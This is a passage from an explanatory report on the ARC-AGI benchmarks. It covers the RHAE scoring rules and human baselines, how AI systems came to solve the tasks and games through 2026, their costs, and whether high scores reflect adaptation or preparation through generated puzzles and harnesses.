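Game score:    E = min( (1 + 2 + ... + k) / (1 + 2 + ... + n),
                        (1·S1 + 2·S2 + ... + k·Sk) / (1 + 2 + ... + n) )

Total score:   the average of E over all games
```

Here h is the human baseline for the level, a is the number of actions the agent took, n is the number of levels in the game, and k is the number of levels the agent completed. An unfinished level scores zero, and the agent must finish each level to reach the next.

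Suppose a game has five levels, and the human baselines for the first three are 10, 12 and 20 actions. An agent completes those levels in 10, 24 and 20 actions, then fails the fourth.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | – | failed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
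| 5 | – | not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.5 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 30% for the game. The first term of the game score sets an upper limit, which here is (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If the agent had completed the same three levels in half as many actions as the baseline, each would have scored 1.15 and the weighted average would have been 46%, but the agent would have received only 40%. Completing four of the five levels raises the limit to 66.7%.

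ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels differ so much in length. In the game vc33, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth about fifty. If actions were totaled over the whole game, a little waste on the sixth level would hide how efficiently the first was played. Later levels get more weight because they require more understanding and are harder to pass by chance.

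The 20 April 2026 version of the technical paper differs slightly from these rules. Its formula caps h/a at 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, although its text gives the maximum as 115%. The current rules square h/a before applying the cap, so an agent reaches the maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

The paper also uses five levels per game in its formula as a convenient example, although its design rules require at least six. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays these games, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, and ARC Prize's records show six to ten in each. In a ten-level game, the weights add up to 55, so the first level is worth less than 2% of the score and the last about 18%.

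### Who sets the human baseline

ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the "upper median" of the action counts of testers who completed it. It ranks these testers from fewest actions to most and takes the middle one, or the one with more actions if two are in the middle. The third-ranked tester therefore sets the baseline whether four or five people completed the level. Different people can set the baseline for different levels of the same game.

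The rule was stricter when the benchmark came out in March 2026, because the baseline was the second-best tester and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* dates the current baseline and the 115% limit to 14 April 2026. If the second-best tester needed 20 actions and the median tester 30, an agent that took 60 would have scored 11% for the level under the old rule and would score 25% now. Scores from before the change are not strictly comparable with later ones, although ARC Prize puts the overall effect at only about half a percentage point.

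ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the changes. In at least one level, an early choice that players had to make blindly could rule out the shortest solution, so scoring against a very low baseline partly rewarded luck. The old limit also meant that a player who beat the baseline easily on every level but one could not reach 100%.

The new limit lets an agent make up for a slightly weak level with higher scores on others. In a five-level game, an agent that scores 1.15 on each of the first four levels can take 23 actions on the last, against a baseline of 20, and still get 100%. So ARC Prize is not quite right to say that a score of 100% means the AI matched the baseline on every level.

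The baseline probably includes more actions than careful players would need. Testers earned $5 for each game they finished, with no bonus for using fewer actions, so those in a hurry had good reason to press keys and see what happened. Some still restarted levels to find a shorter solution.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) said: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." These figures measure different things. The AI figure is an average RHAE score. The human figure means that at least two testers completed each game, however many others did not. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at the time that people and machines were not scored on the same scale.

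ARC Prize has since published the results for the 25 public games. Testers played them 342 times and completed every level in 145 of those plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of fourteen finished bp35.

An ordinary tester can also fall far short of 100%. In the records for the six-level game sp80, two of the twelve players finished, one completed five levels, two completed four, and the rest completed two or fewer. The limit on scores for unfinished games would have kept the players' average below about 35% even if they had all played with perfect efficiency.

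The baseline includes only players who completed the level. For the last level of sp80, that is just two people, and the slower one sets the baseline. The baseline therefore represents a typical successful player, but most players fail the hard levels. *momom2's Shortform*, a critique of the benchmark, estimates that the average human would score between 40% and 80%. This is a guess from the technical paper's graphs, made with help from an AI model, but the completion figures also point to an average well below 100%.

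The human figures for the three benchmarks look alike and mean different things:

| Benchmark | Figure for humans | What it means | How ordinary testers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | The score of one person on the private tasks | 64% on the public evaluation tasks, in an independent study of online workers |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | At least two people solved each task, or at least one of its test inputs | 66% of attempted test inputs |
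| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | At least two people completed each game | Completed 42% of plays of the public games |

The claim that people can solve these games on first sight still holds, since at least two players did so for each game. Many of the others gave up early, with the median unsuccessful attempt lasting under six minutes. But an AI system that scores 60% has not necessarily done worse than the average person. A proper comparison would calculate RHAE for each human play, including the unfinished ones. ARC Prize has released recordings that make this possible for the public games.

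### Why ARC Prize squares the efficiency

The idea of scoring efficiency comes from robotics, where a measure called Success weighted by Path Length gives a robot credit for reaching its destination and more credit for taking a direct route. That measure uses a simple ratio, which ARC Prize thought too generous, so RHAE squares the ratio. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% under RHAE instead of 50%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1% instead of 10%.

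In practice the second agent would score zero, because the official tests, to save money, stop an agent on any level once it has used five times the human median. An agent that only just finishes within this limit gets 4% for the level, so the cut-off makes little difference to scores.

momom2 objects that there is no good reason to punish below-human performance so heavily. In momom2's view, the squaring and the extra weight on later levels make RHAE informative only for agents that are already close to human level. Below that, scores bunch up near zero, and a real improvement may hardly show. An agent that cuts its actions from five times the baseline to three times goes from 4% to 11% on a level, whereas a simple ratio would show a rise from 20% to 33%.

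RHAE also shows little about performance above human level, because no game score can exceed 100%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline in one of its September 2026 runs. It had to report this separately because RHAE could not show it.

momom2 also considers the baselines noisy, and squaring makes this worse. Suppose the true human median for a level is 20 actions, but the handful of testers who finished it happened to have a median of 25. An agent that takes 40 actions should get 25%, and it gets 39%. Under a simple ratio the error would be smaller, 62.5% in place of 50%. Some of this noise should cancel out over 55 games, but it matters for anyone comparing results on a single game.

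Another problem is that the score combines how many levels an agent completes with how efficiently it completes them. In a five-level game, an agent that completes every level with twice the human number of actions scores 25%. An agent that matches people on the first three levels but never gets past the fourth scores 40%. Many people would consider the first agent the better player, and you can't tell from the score alone whether an agent lost points for inefficiency or for unfinished levels.

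ARC Prize defends squaring as a way to discourage blind search. Slow exploration does suggest a poor grasp of the game, but the check against random play and the limit on actions already make blind search unrewarding. Squaring has also mattered less than either side expected. ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems would solve games but waste actions. It now reports that the leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do. For such models, a simple ratio and a squared one give similar results. Showing the share of levels completed next to every RHAE score would still help readers.

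## How did AI systems come to solve them?

Until 2024, the leading entries in ARC competitions were programs that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Language models then overtook them, at first with extra training on each task and later with long reasoning. In November 2026, the best model scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Searching through hand-written operations

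The winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks with a brute-force program search. For the odd-one-out task in the first chapter, a developer might have supplied the operations "split the grid into objects", "count how often each colour occurs" and "keep the object with the lowest count", and the search would have found the right sequence by trial and error.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes this as the dominant approach for the next three years. Neural networks performed far worse. No deep-learning entry scored above 1% in 2020, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks when researchers asked it directly for the answers.

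Such a search fails whenever a rule needs an operation that the developer didn't think of. Ryan Greenblatt's entry, which scored 43% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, avoided this problem by having a language model write the code. GPT-4o produced many Python programs for each task, and Greenblatt kept those that reproduced the demonstrations.

Search without a neural network is still extremely cheap. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that looks for the shortest rule that accounts for the demonstrations. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Case and Danger take this score as evidence that the two approaches work better together, but the evidence is thin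 because another team's runs of that network alone averaged 28.96% and varied by about two points from run to run.

### Test-time training

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These normally stay fixed once the network is in use, but in test-time training, the system briefly trains the network again on each task's demonstration pairs before trying to solve it. In 2024, a team called the ARChitects used this method to score 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

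Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, outline how the system worked. The team first trained a language model to write output grids as text. For each new task, the system then had to create useful training material from two or three input-output pairs. One way is to hide the output of one pair and have the network predict it from the others. Rotating, mirroring and recolouring the grids can produce more of these exercises.

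The odd-one-out task has two demonstration pairs, red-blue-blue and yellow-green-yellow. They yield exercises like these:

| Exercise | Solved example | New input | Correct output keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | red, blue, blue → red | yellow, green, yellow | green |
| Pairs swapped | yellow, green, yellow → green | red, blue, blue | red |
| Swapped and mirrored | yellow, green, yellow → green | blue, blue, red | red |
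| Recoloured | grey, orange, orange → grey | pink, red, pink | red |

In the first exercise, a network that favours "keep the leftmost square" answers yellow. The training step then changes its weights to make green more likely. The recoloured copies stop it from learning that red or green squares are special. Each change to the grids, such as a recolouring or rotation, applies to all the grids in a copy, so a rule such as "move everything left" becomes "move everything up" in a rotated copy and still makes sense.

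If black stays black, there are 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 ways to recolour the four colours in these pairs. The grids also have four distinct orientations, since turning them upside down changes nothing. Combining the recolourings and orientations gives 12,096 versions of this two-example task.

After this training, the network generates candidate answers for the real test input. The ARChitects' system explored every way of filling in the grid whose probability stayed above a cut-off, then checked how probable each candidate was in other versions of the puzzle, such as its mirror image. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to the wrong answer, an orange square on the left, and 0.4 to the correct answer, a grey square. In the mirrored version, it assigns 0.1 to orange and 0.6 to grey. Multiplying each answer's two probabilities gives 0.05 for orange and 0.24 for grey, so the system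 ranks grey first.

NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won the 2025 competition with the same basic method, scoring 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Its network had about four billion weights, and the team had trained it beforehand on 3.26 million puzzle samples, many of them from puzzles that other language models had generated. NVIDIA explains that the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns", because the team had put so much of the work into the practice puzzles.

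The runner-up, with 16.53%, was a new system from the ARChitects. An ordinary language model writes a grid cell by cell and cannot correct an early mistake. The ARChitects switched to a masked diffusion model, which starts with every cell of the output hidden, fills in the whole grid and then repeatedly refines its predictions. They also changed how the model represents positions, so that it treats the grid as two-dimensional.

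### Long reasoning

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The model wrote out a very long chain of reasoning for each task before answering. It had no hand-written grid operations, and its weights did not change between tasks.

One way to train a model to do this is to let it attempt many problems, keep the attempts that reach the right answer and train it on those. ARC suits this method well because a program can check whether a grid is exactly right. The model gets better at reasoning that leads to correct answers, which includes testing ideas and dropping those that fail. ARC Prize (2025) quotes a reasoning trace in which a model called QwQ 32B generates the idea that each input row appears three times in the output, then finds that the third output row doesn't fit.

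Models can use very different amounts of reasoning on the same task. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text), while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote 138,000. Both solved it, so the extra reasoning was unnecessary there, but on harder tasks it lets a model check its work.

It also made o3 very expensive. Vahdati and colleagues report that a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 per task, which they call a 390-fold improvement in efficiency. That implies o3 cost about $4,500 per task.

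ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for these models at first. Vahdati and colleagues report that scores consistently fall by a factor of 2.5 to 3 from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, and attribute this to fundamental limits on how AI systems combine rules. But in their own figures, GPT-5.2 Pro drops from 90.5% to 54.2%, a factor of only 1.7. By November 2026 the gap for the best model had shrunk to less than three percentage points, so a fundamental limit did not cause the early drop.

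### Refinement loops

In a refinement loop, the system generates a solution, checks it against the demonstration pairs and uses the errors to generate a better one. For the odd-one-out task, the first solution might be "keep the leftmost square". This rule works for the first pair, where it keeps the red square, but fails on the second, where it keeps a yellow square instead of the green one. The system passes this error back to the language model, which might then produce "keep the square whose colour occurs once". This rule fits both pairs, so the system applies it to the test input.

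Jeremy Berman, an independent developer, ran this process on a population of solutions. In his first system, a language model wrote hundreds of candidate Python functions. The system ranked them by how well they did on the demonstrations, and the model developed the best ones further. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman explains that he replaced Python with plain English for ARC-AGI-2 because many of the new rules were awkward to express in code. A computer cannot run English directly, so a second language model follows each set of instructions on the demonstration inputs, and the system compares the results with the correct outputs.

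In late 2025, refinement loops produced the highest scores on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize tested one by the company Poetiq, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31. On 25 December 2025, Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2 for under $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The solver described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* scored 72.9% on the semi-private tasks in February 2026, at $38.99 per task.

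These loops depend on being able to check candidate rules. The demonstration pairs that come with each ARC task provide an exact test, which most problems outside ARC lack. Even so, a rule that passes may be wrong, since an incorrect rule can also fit every pair.

ARC Prize expected companies to build such loops into their own products. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2026, well above the best scores from loops the previous winter, but its official score doesn't show how much the model checks and revises its work internally.

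### Small networks trained only on ARC

All the language models above were trained on huge amounts of text before they were given an ARC task. A few researchers instead trained very small networks on ARC data alone. The best known of these networks is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, which has 7 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth as many as NVARC.

TRM keeps a draft answer and a separate set of internal numbers that serve as working memory. It updates the working memory several times, using the task and the current draft, and then uses the working memory to revise the draft. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

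CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. For each task, it starts with random weights and trains on that task alone. Training searches for the most compact description of the task's grids, on the principle that a short description has to use the rule. For example, listing every cell of the odd-one-out grids takes much more space than stating which square stays. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per task on a single graphics card.

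In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained another small network from scratch on the public training and evaluation tasks, with the test answers hidden. The entire run cost 67 cents, or less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 evaluation tasks. The network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

Everything in these systems comes from ARC or from their developers' design choices, so we know much more about their priors than about a language model's. Their results show that a solver can find many of ARC-AGI-1's rules without language or general knowledge. For most of this period they did badly on ARC-AGI-2, where several rules interact. But in the 2026 competition, a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, more than NVARC scored a year earlier with a network about fifty times larger.

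### The 2026 competitions

Competition entries run under strict limits that rule out the leading commercial models. For ARC-AGI-2, a system has four modest graphics cards (NVIDIA L4s), no internet access and twelve hours to attempt 240 hidden tasks, an average of three minutes per task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) gives the target as 85% on the private tasks and 2026 as the benchmark's last year in the contest.

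ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won with 91.25%. Four teams passed 85%. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. All the winning systems are open source and run offline.

Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but does not explain how Chen's system works. Nguyen and Trinh, who entered the same competition, describe in detail what a team can do within the limits. Their best system scored 56.67% on the semi-private tasks, so it accounts for only part of the rise.

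They tried three openly available models. The first was NVARC's network, which they trained further on 1,920 real ARC tasks and ran more efficiently. This raised its average score from 28.96% to 33.06%. They also built a program that generated 95,993 synthetic tasks from 12,000 different rules, but none of the networks they trained on synthetic tasks did better than the one trained on real tasks alone. Their synthetic grids were larger than typical ARC grids and always had six colours, so the result may not hold for other synthetic tasks. NVARC's network had also already trained on many other synthetic puzzles.

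The second was Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the contest hardware, it had time to write about 62,000 tokens per test input, enough for one long attempt but not two. Nguyen and Trinh therefore had the system start a long attempt on every input before it began a second attempt on any. They capped the length of the reasoning and had the model write a Python program after each answer. If the program reproduced the demonstrations, its output could serve as the second attempt. The score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because of these changes in how they ran the model. ARC Prize had measured 42.4% for the unmodified model with no time limit.

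The third and best was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion at a time. Each layer contains 512 small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. The full model used so much memory that the graphics cards could work on only a few tasks at once. Nguyen and Trinh removed the experts that contributed least, leaving 296 per layer, which freed memory for more tasks. They also gave the model a tool for checking its programs.

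This account suggests that much of the progress in 2026 came from better open reasoning models and from getting them to run within the available time and memory. In December 2025, ARC Prize judged that reaching high accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 was mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so efficiently still needed new scientific ideas. Within a year, four teams had reached high accuracy efficiently. Chen's code may show whether this took a new idea or only a lot of engineering.

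The ARC-AGI-3 competition was even more restrictive, allowing one graphics card and nine hours for the whole set of hidden games. Tufa Labs, which also came second on ARC-AGI-2, won with 72.56%. The system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) scored 16.53%, 13.7 times the first mid-competition prizewinner's score, which was therefore about 1.2%. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first prize for papers with a method that stores all of a model's observations and actions in a game and lets the model search this record with code.

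### Official scores of the leading models

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the scores of commercial models by date. A selection from 2026:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
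| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Ten models on the full list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and none scores higher. These models come from three companies, so they are unlikely to have stopped at the same score by chance. Perhaps the last task or two contain a mistake or have a second reasonable answer. Whatever the reason, ARC-AGI-1 can no longer rank the best models.

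The scores in the ARC-AGI-3 column are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. For example, GPT-6.2 scored 100% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between moves and 70.3% without this help.

### How models learned to play ARC-AGI-3

In the months after ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models could hardly play it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games. AI tools compared each run with a written strategy for the game, and researchers then checked the findings by hand.

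The most common failure was that a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture shown in the corner. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had seen one key turn the container and another apply paint, but it never combined the two into a plan and scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for others in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout and wasted its actions testing that idea. The designers had kept familiar objects out of the games to prevent such mistakes, but a slight visual resemblance was enough to cause them.

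In other cases, a model finished a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The first level was simple enough that the mistake didn't matter, but the second required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model kept clicking the targets.

ARC Prize also found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, and stick to it. GPT-5.5 generated more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but often didn't act on it. In ar25, where objects move as mirror images, it described the mirroring correctly but then kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris or the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5's normal runs contained no readable reasoning, so the researchers studied separate runs in which they prompted it to explain itself, which makes the comparison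 slightly uneven.

GPT-6 Astra, the version of GPT-6 that ARC Prize analysed in September 2026, kept much more precise notes. As it played, it invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next. One note in the game wa30 reads `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, which gives the turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything and which way it faces. In s5i5, a game with mechanisms that change length, it wrote a plan as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 stand for the colours of the mechanisms.

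Notes like these address the earlier models' failures fairly directly. A player who writes down how each control changes the state of the game can work out a sequence of moves before making any, and can reuse the rules on the next level. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline in one of its runs. When a harness let Astra run code, ARC Prize saw it also write small programs for each game. For the maze game tu93, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened.

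ARC Prize did not test how Astra would have played without its shorthand notes, so they may reflect its understanding rather than explain its success. An experiment with an older model gives stronger evidence that explicit rules help. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything seen so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 scored 13.33% on the public games on its own and 95.35% with the harness. Zeng and colleagues reran the games that went badly at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raises the score somewhat, but reruns alone could hardly account for a gain of 82 points.

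### What a solution costs

The chart on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, which ARC Prize calls "a key measure of efficiency". For ARC-AGI-2, the range is very wide:

| System | Date | Score | Test set | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 2026 | 13.33% | Public | $0.000035 |
| NVARC | November 2025 | 24.03% | Private | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | Semi-private | $2.20 |
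| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 42.4% | Semi-private | $0.45 |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 54% | Semi-private | $31 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 54.2% | Semi-private | $15.72 |
| *Modality-Driven Search* | February 2026 | 72.9% | Semi-private | $38.99 |

The cost per task has fallen quickly. A score of about 40% cost $2.20 per task in December 2025 and $0.45 the following August. Chen's system, which scored 91.25%, runs within the same hardware limits as NVARC's entry, so if NVARC used most of its allowance, Chen's system should cost roughly 20 cents per task too. That would be less than a hundredth of what a score of 72.9% cost in February.

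These figures cover only the cost of solving the tasks, not what the developers spent beforehand on training the model and generating practice puzzles, which is a large part of the work for a system like NVARC's. Cost per task also differs from efficiency as Chollet defines it, which compares what a system learns with how much knowledge and experience it needed. A system that did most of its learning in advance may cost less per task than one that works out every rule from scratch.

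The action count in ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Chollet meant. By that measure, Astra did better than the typical successful human tester, but it cost more. Its best run on the 55 semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they finished. People finished 42% of their attempts at the public games, so a completed game cost about $35, a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

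ARC Prize also compares Astra's price with the cost of the electricity to power a human brain for one game, which would be less than a tenth of a cent. But Astra's price covers hardware and the company's other expenses as well as electricity, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. A higher reasoning setting doesn't necessarily make a run more expensive. With the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra cost $23,457 at the lowest setting and $17,332 at the highest.

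## Do high scores come from adapting to new tasks or from preparation?

High scores on the ARC benchmarks probably come from both adaptation and preparation. Official scores are for hidden tasks, which nobody outside ARC Prize has seen, so few if any of the correct answers can have been memorized. But a developer can still prepare a system for these tasks by training the model on huge numbers of similar puzzles, or by building strategies or a better memory into the harness, the software around the model.

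### Training on generated puzzles

A reasoning model can generate its own training data. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a developer asks a model to write and solve new ARC-like puzzles, checks the solutions with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. The developer then repeats the process with the improved model. Because nobody needs to write the puzzles by hand, the loop can run to millions of tasks.

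For the odd-one-out task in the first chapter, the model might write a short program that places three coloured squares at random and outputs only the one whose colour occurs once. That program can produce any number of practice grids with known answers. The model might then write variations, such as keeping the odd shape instead of the odd colour, or keeping the odd square and moving it to the edge. After enough rounds, a hidden task about an object with an odd number of holes is no longer very new to the model.

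As a rough calculation, suppose every rule is a sequence of three operations from a list of 200, which makes 8 million possible rules. If a developer generates 3 million puzzles, about as many as NVARC's team used, and picks the rule for each at random, about 31% of all possible rules will appear in training. If a hidden task uses one of the others, the model will still have trained on about 190 of the 597 rules that differ from it in only one operation. Real ARC rules don't come from a fixed list, so nobody can do this calculation for an actual model.

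The result resembles Chollet's hashtable, except that the model stores ways of reasoning instead of answers. It also gets around his requirement of developer-aware generalisation, because the developer has prepared for the type of task without seeing the task itself.

The ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests that this has happened to both earlier benchmarks, "either incidentally or intentionally". But Nguyen and Trinh found that generated puzzles don't always help, and the small networks trained from scratch did fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 without millions of them.

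### The colour code in Gemini 3's reasoning

ARC Prize's main evidence comes from its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as numbers, with a prompt that didn't mention ARC or the colours the numbers stood for. In its reasoning, it still wrote, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's usual palette uses green for 3 and magenta for 6.

This is unlikely to be a lucky guess. Even a model that knew ARC's ten colours but matched them to the ten digits at random would get both of these right only once in 90 tries. Gemini 3 must have recognised the layout of the grids and known the palette that goes with it. ARC Prize concludes that the model was trained on plenty of ARC data.

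It is much harder to tell what kind of data the model learned the palette from. The palette has been public since 2019 in code, papers and online discussions, so a model could learn it by reading about ARC without practising on a single puzzle. The trace is therefore equally consistent with deliberate training on millions of generated tasks and with ordinary training on web text. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't help a model find a puzzle's rule.

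The trace is also no evidence that Gemini 3 had seen hidden answers. ARC Prize says the trace comes from its published results for the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, whose solutions are online. The trace does show that a leading model doesn't come to an ARC task as a beginner. ARC Prize's human testers mostly did, so they also had to work out what sort of puzzle they were looking at.

### What a hidden set can rule out

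Chollet and colleagues report leading scores only for the semi-private and private sets, to reduce the risk that a system is repeating what it has already seen. Hidden tasks are a good defence against memorised answers, because a system that relies on them will score higher on public tasks than on hidden ones.

Hidden tasks are a poor defence against practice on generated puzzles. If the public and hidden tasks are of the same kind, a model that has practised on millions of imitations will do about equally well on both. It might score 85% on each, and comparing the two scores would not reveal the practice.

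ARC Prize also watches the gap because, under its testing policy, a shrinking gap may be a sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked or that developers have tuned their systems to them. But the gap also shrinks when a model gets better at everything, because two scores near 100% can't be far apart. The best models now score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2, so this check is of little use there.

The policy has two safeguards besides asking companies not to retain the tasks. ARC Prize plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, so that attention moves to fresh tasks before too many companies' computers have processed the old ones. It also requires the commercial services it tests to earn more than $10 million a month, on the reasoning that a company with that many customers has to build models that are useful in general. The revenue requirement seems a weak safeguard, since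 the same company can gain a lot of publicity from a record ARC score.

### Games unlike the public ones

ARC Prize concluded that the hidden tasks in ARC-AGI-3 should differ in kind from the public ones. Suppose the public games were all mazes and sliding-block puzzles. A developer could generate a million more of these to train a model, but a hidden game about mixing colours would still be new to it.

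This makes preparation harder but doesn't prevent it. ARC Prize distinguishes two kinds of overfitting, which here means tailoring a system to the test. Task-specific overfitting uses knowledge of particular games, for example when a developer studies a public game and then tests an agent on it. Domain-specific overfitting uses knowledge of what ARC-AGI-3 games are like in general. They all share the same grid, a small set of controls and a short list of basic concepts, and software can check whether a player has finished a level. A company could therefore run the same loop with games, inventing as many mechanics as possible in the hope of covering those in the hidden games.

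Outsiders can't tell whether any company has done this. In ARC Prize's standard setup, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026, and less than two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. A large improvement in general reasoning or a lot of practice on invented games could explain the jump. Outsiders would need to know what OpenAI trained the model on to tell these explanations apart.

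### Strategies built into the harness

While developing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers didn't have while building them. One harness, from Alexis Fox's team at Duke University, lets a model search its record of the game with Python code.

The effect of the Duke harness varied widely from game to game. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On bp35, it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize calls this "clear evidence" that success with such a harness on games its makers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't.

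The two examples don't quite support that. Neither tr87 nor bp35 is one of the three games the researchers worked on. If the Duke team had not seen tr87 in any form, the 97.1% shows a harness working on an unfamiliar game. And bp35 is very hard for people too, since only two of the fourteen who tried it finished. The model may have failed because the game is difficult, whatever the harness. A better test would compare the average gain on the three known games with the average gain on the other 22.

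The experiment does show that the same model can go from complete failure to near-perfect play when someone changes the software around it, so a low score may be a poor guide to what the model can do. That software can also contain a good deal of human insight. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists results from outside developers, has the Duke team at 50.2% on the public games. ARC Prize itself adapted an existing agent program, OpenClaw, to the games and gave it memory and code tools, but it reached only 5.2%. The two entries may have used different models, but memory and tools were evidently not enough by themselves.

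ARC Prize decided at first that its official tests would use no harness beyond a bare connection to the game. It argued that a truly general system wouldn't need outside help designed for the task, and that the benchmark should not reward the intelligence of the people who built that help. It also expected the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

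### Memory between moves

Even a bare connection involves choices, and one of them mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of the model, did so badly at simple games. Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet neither it nor any other leading model had got past the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game.

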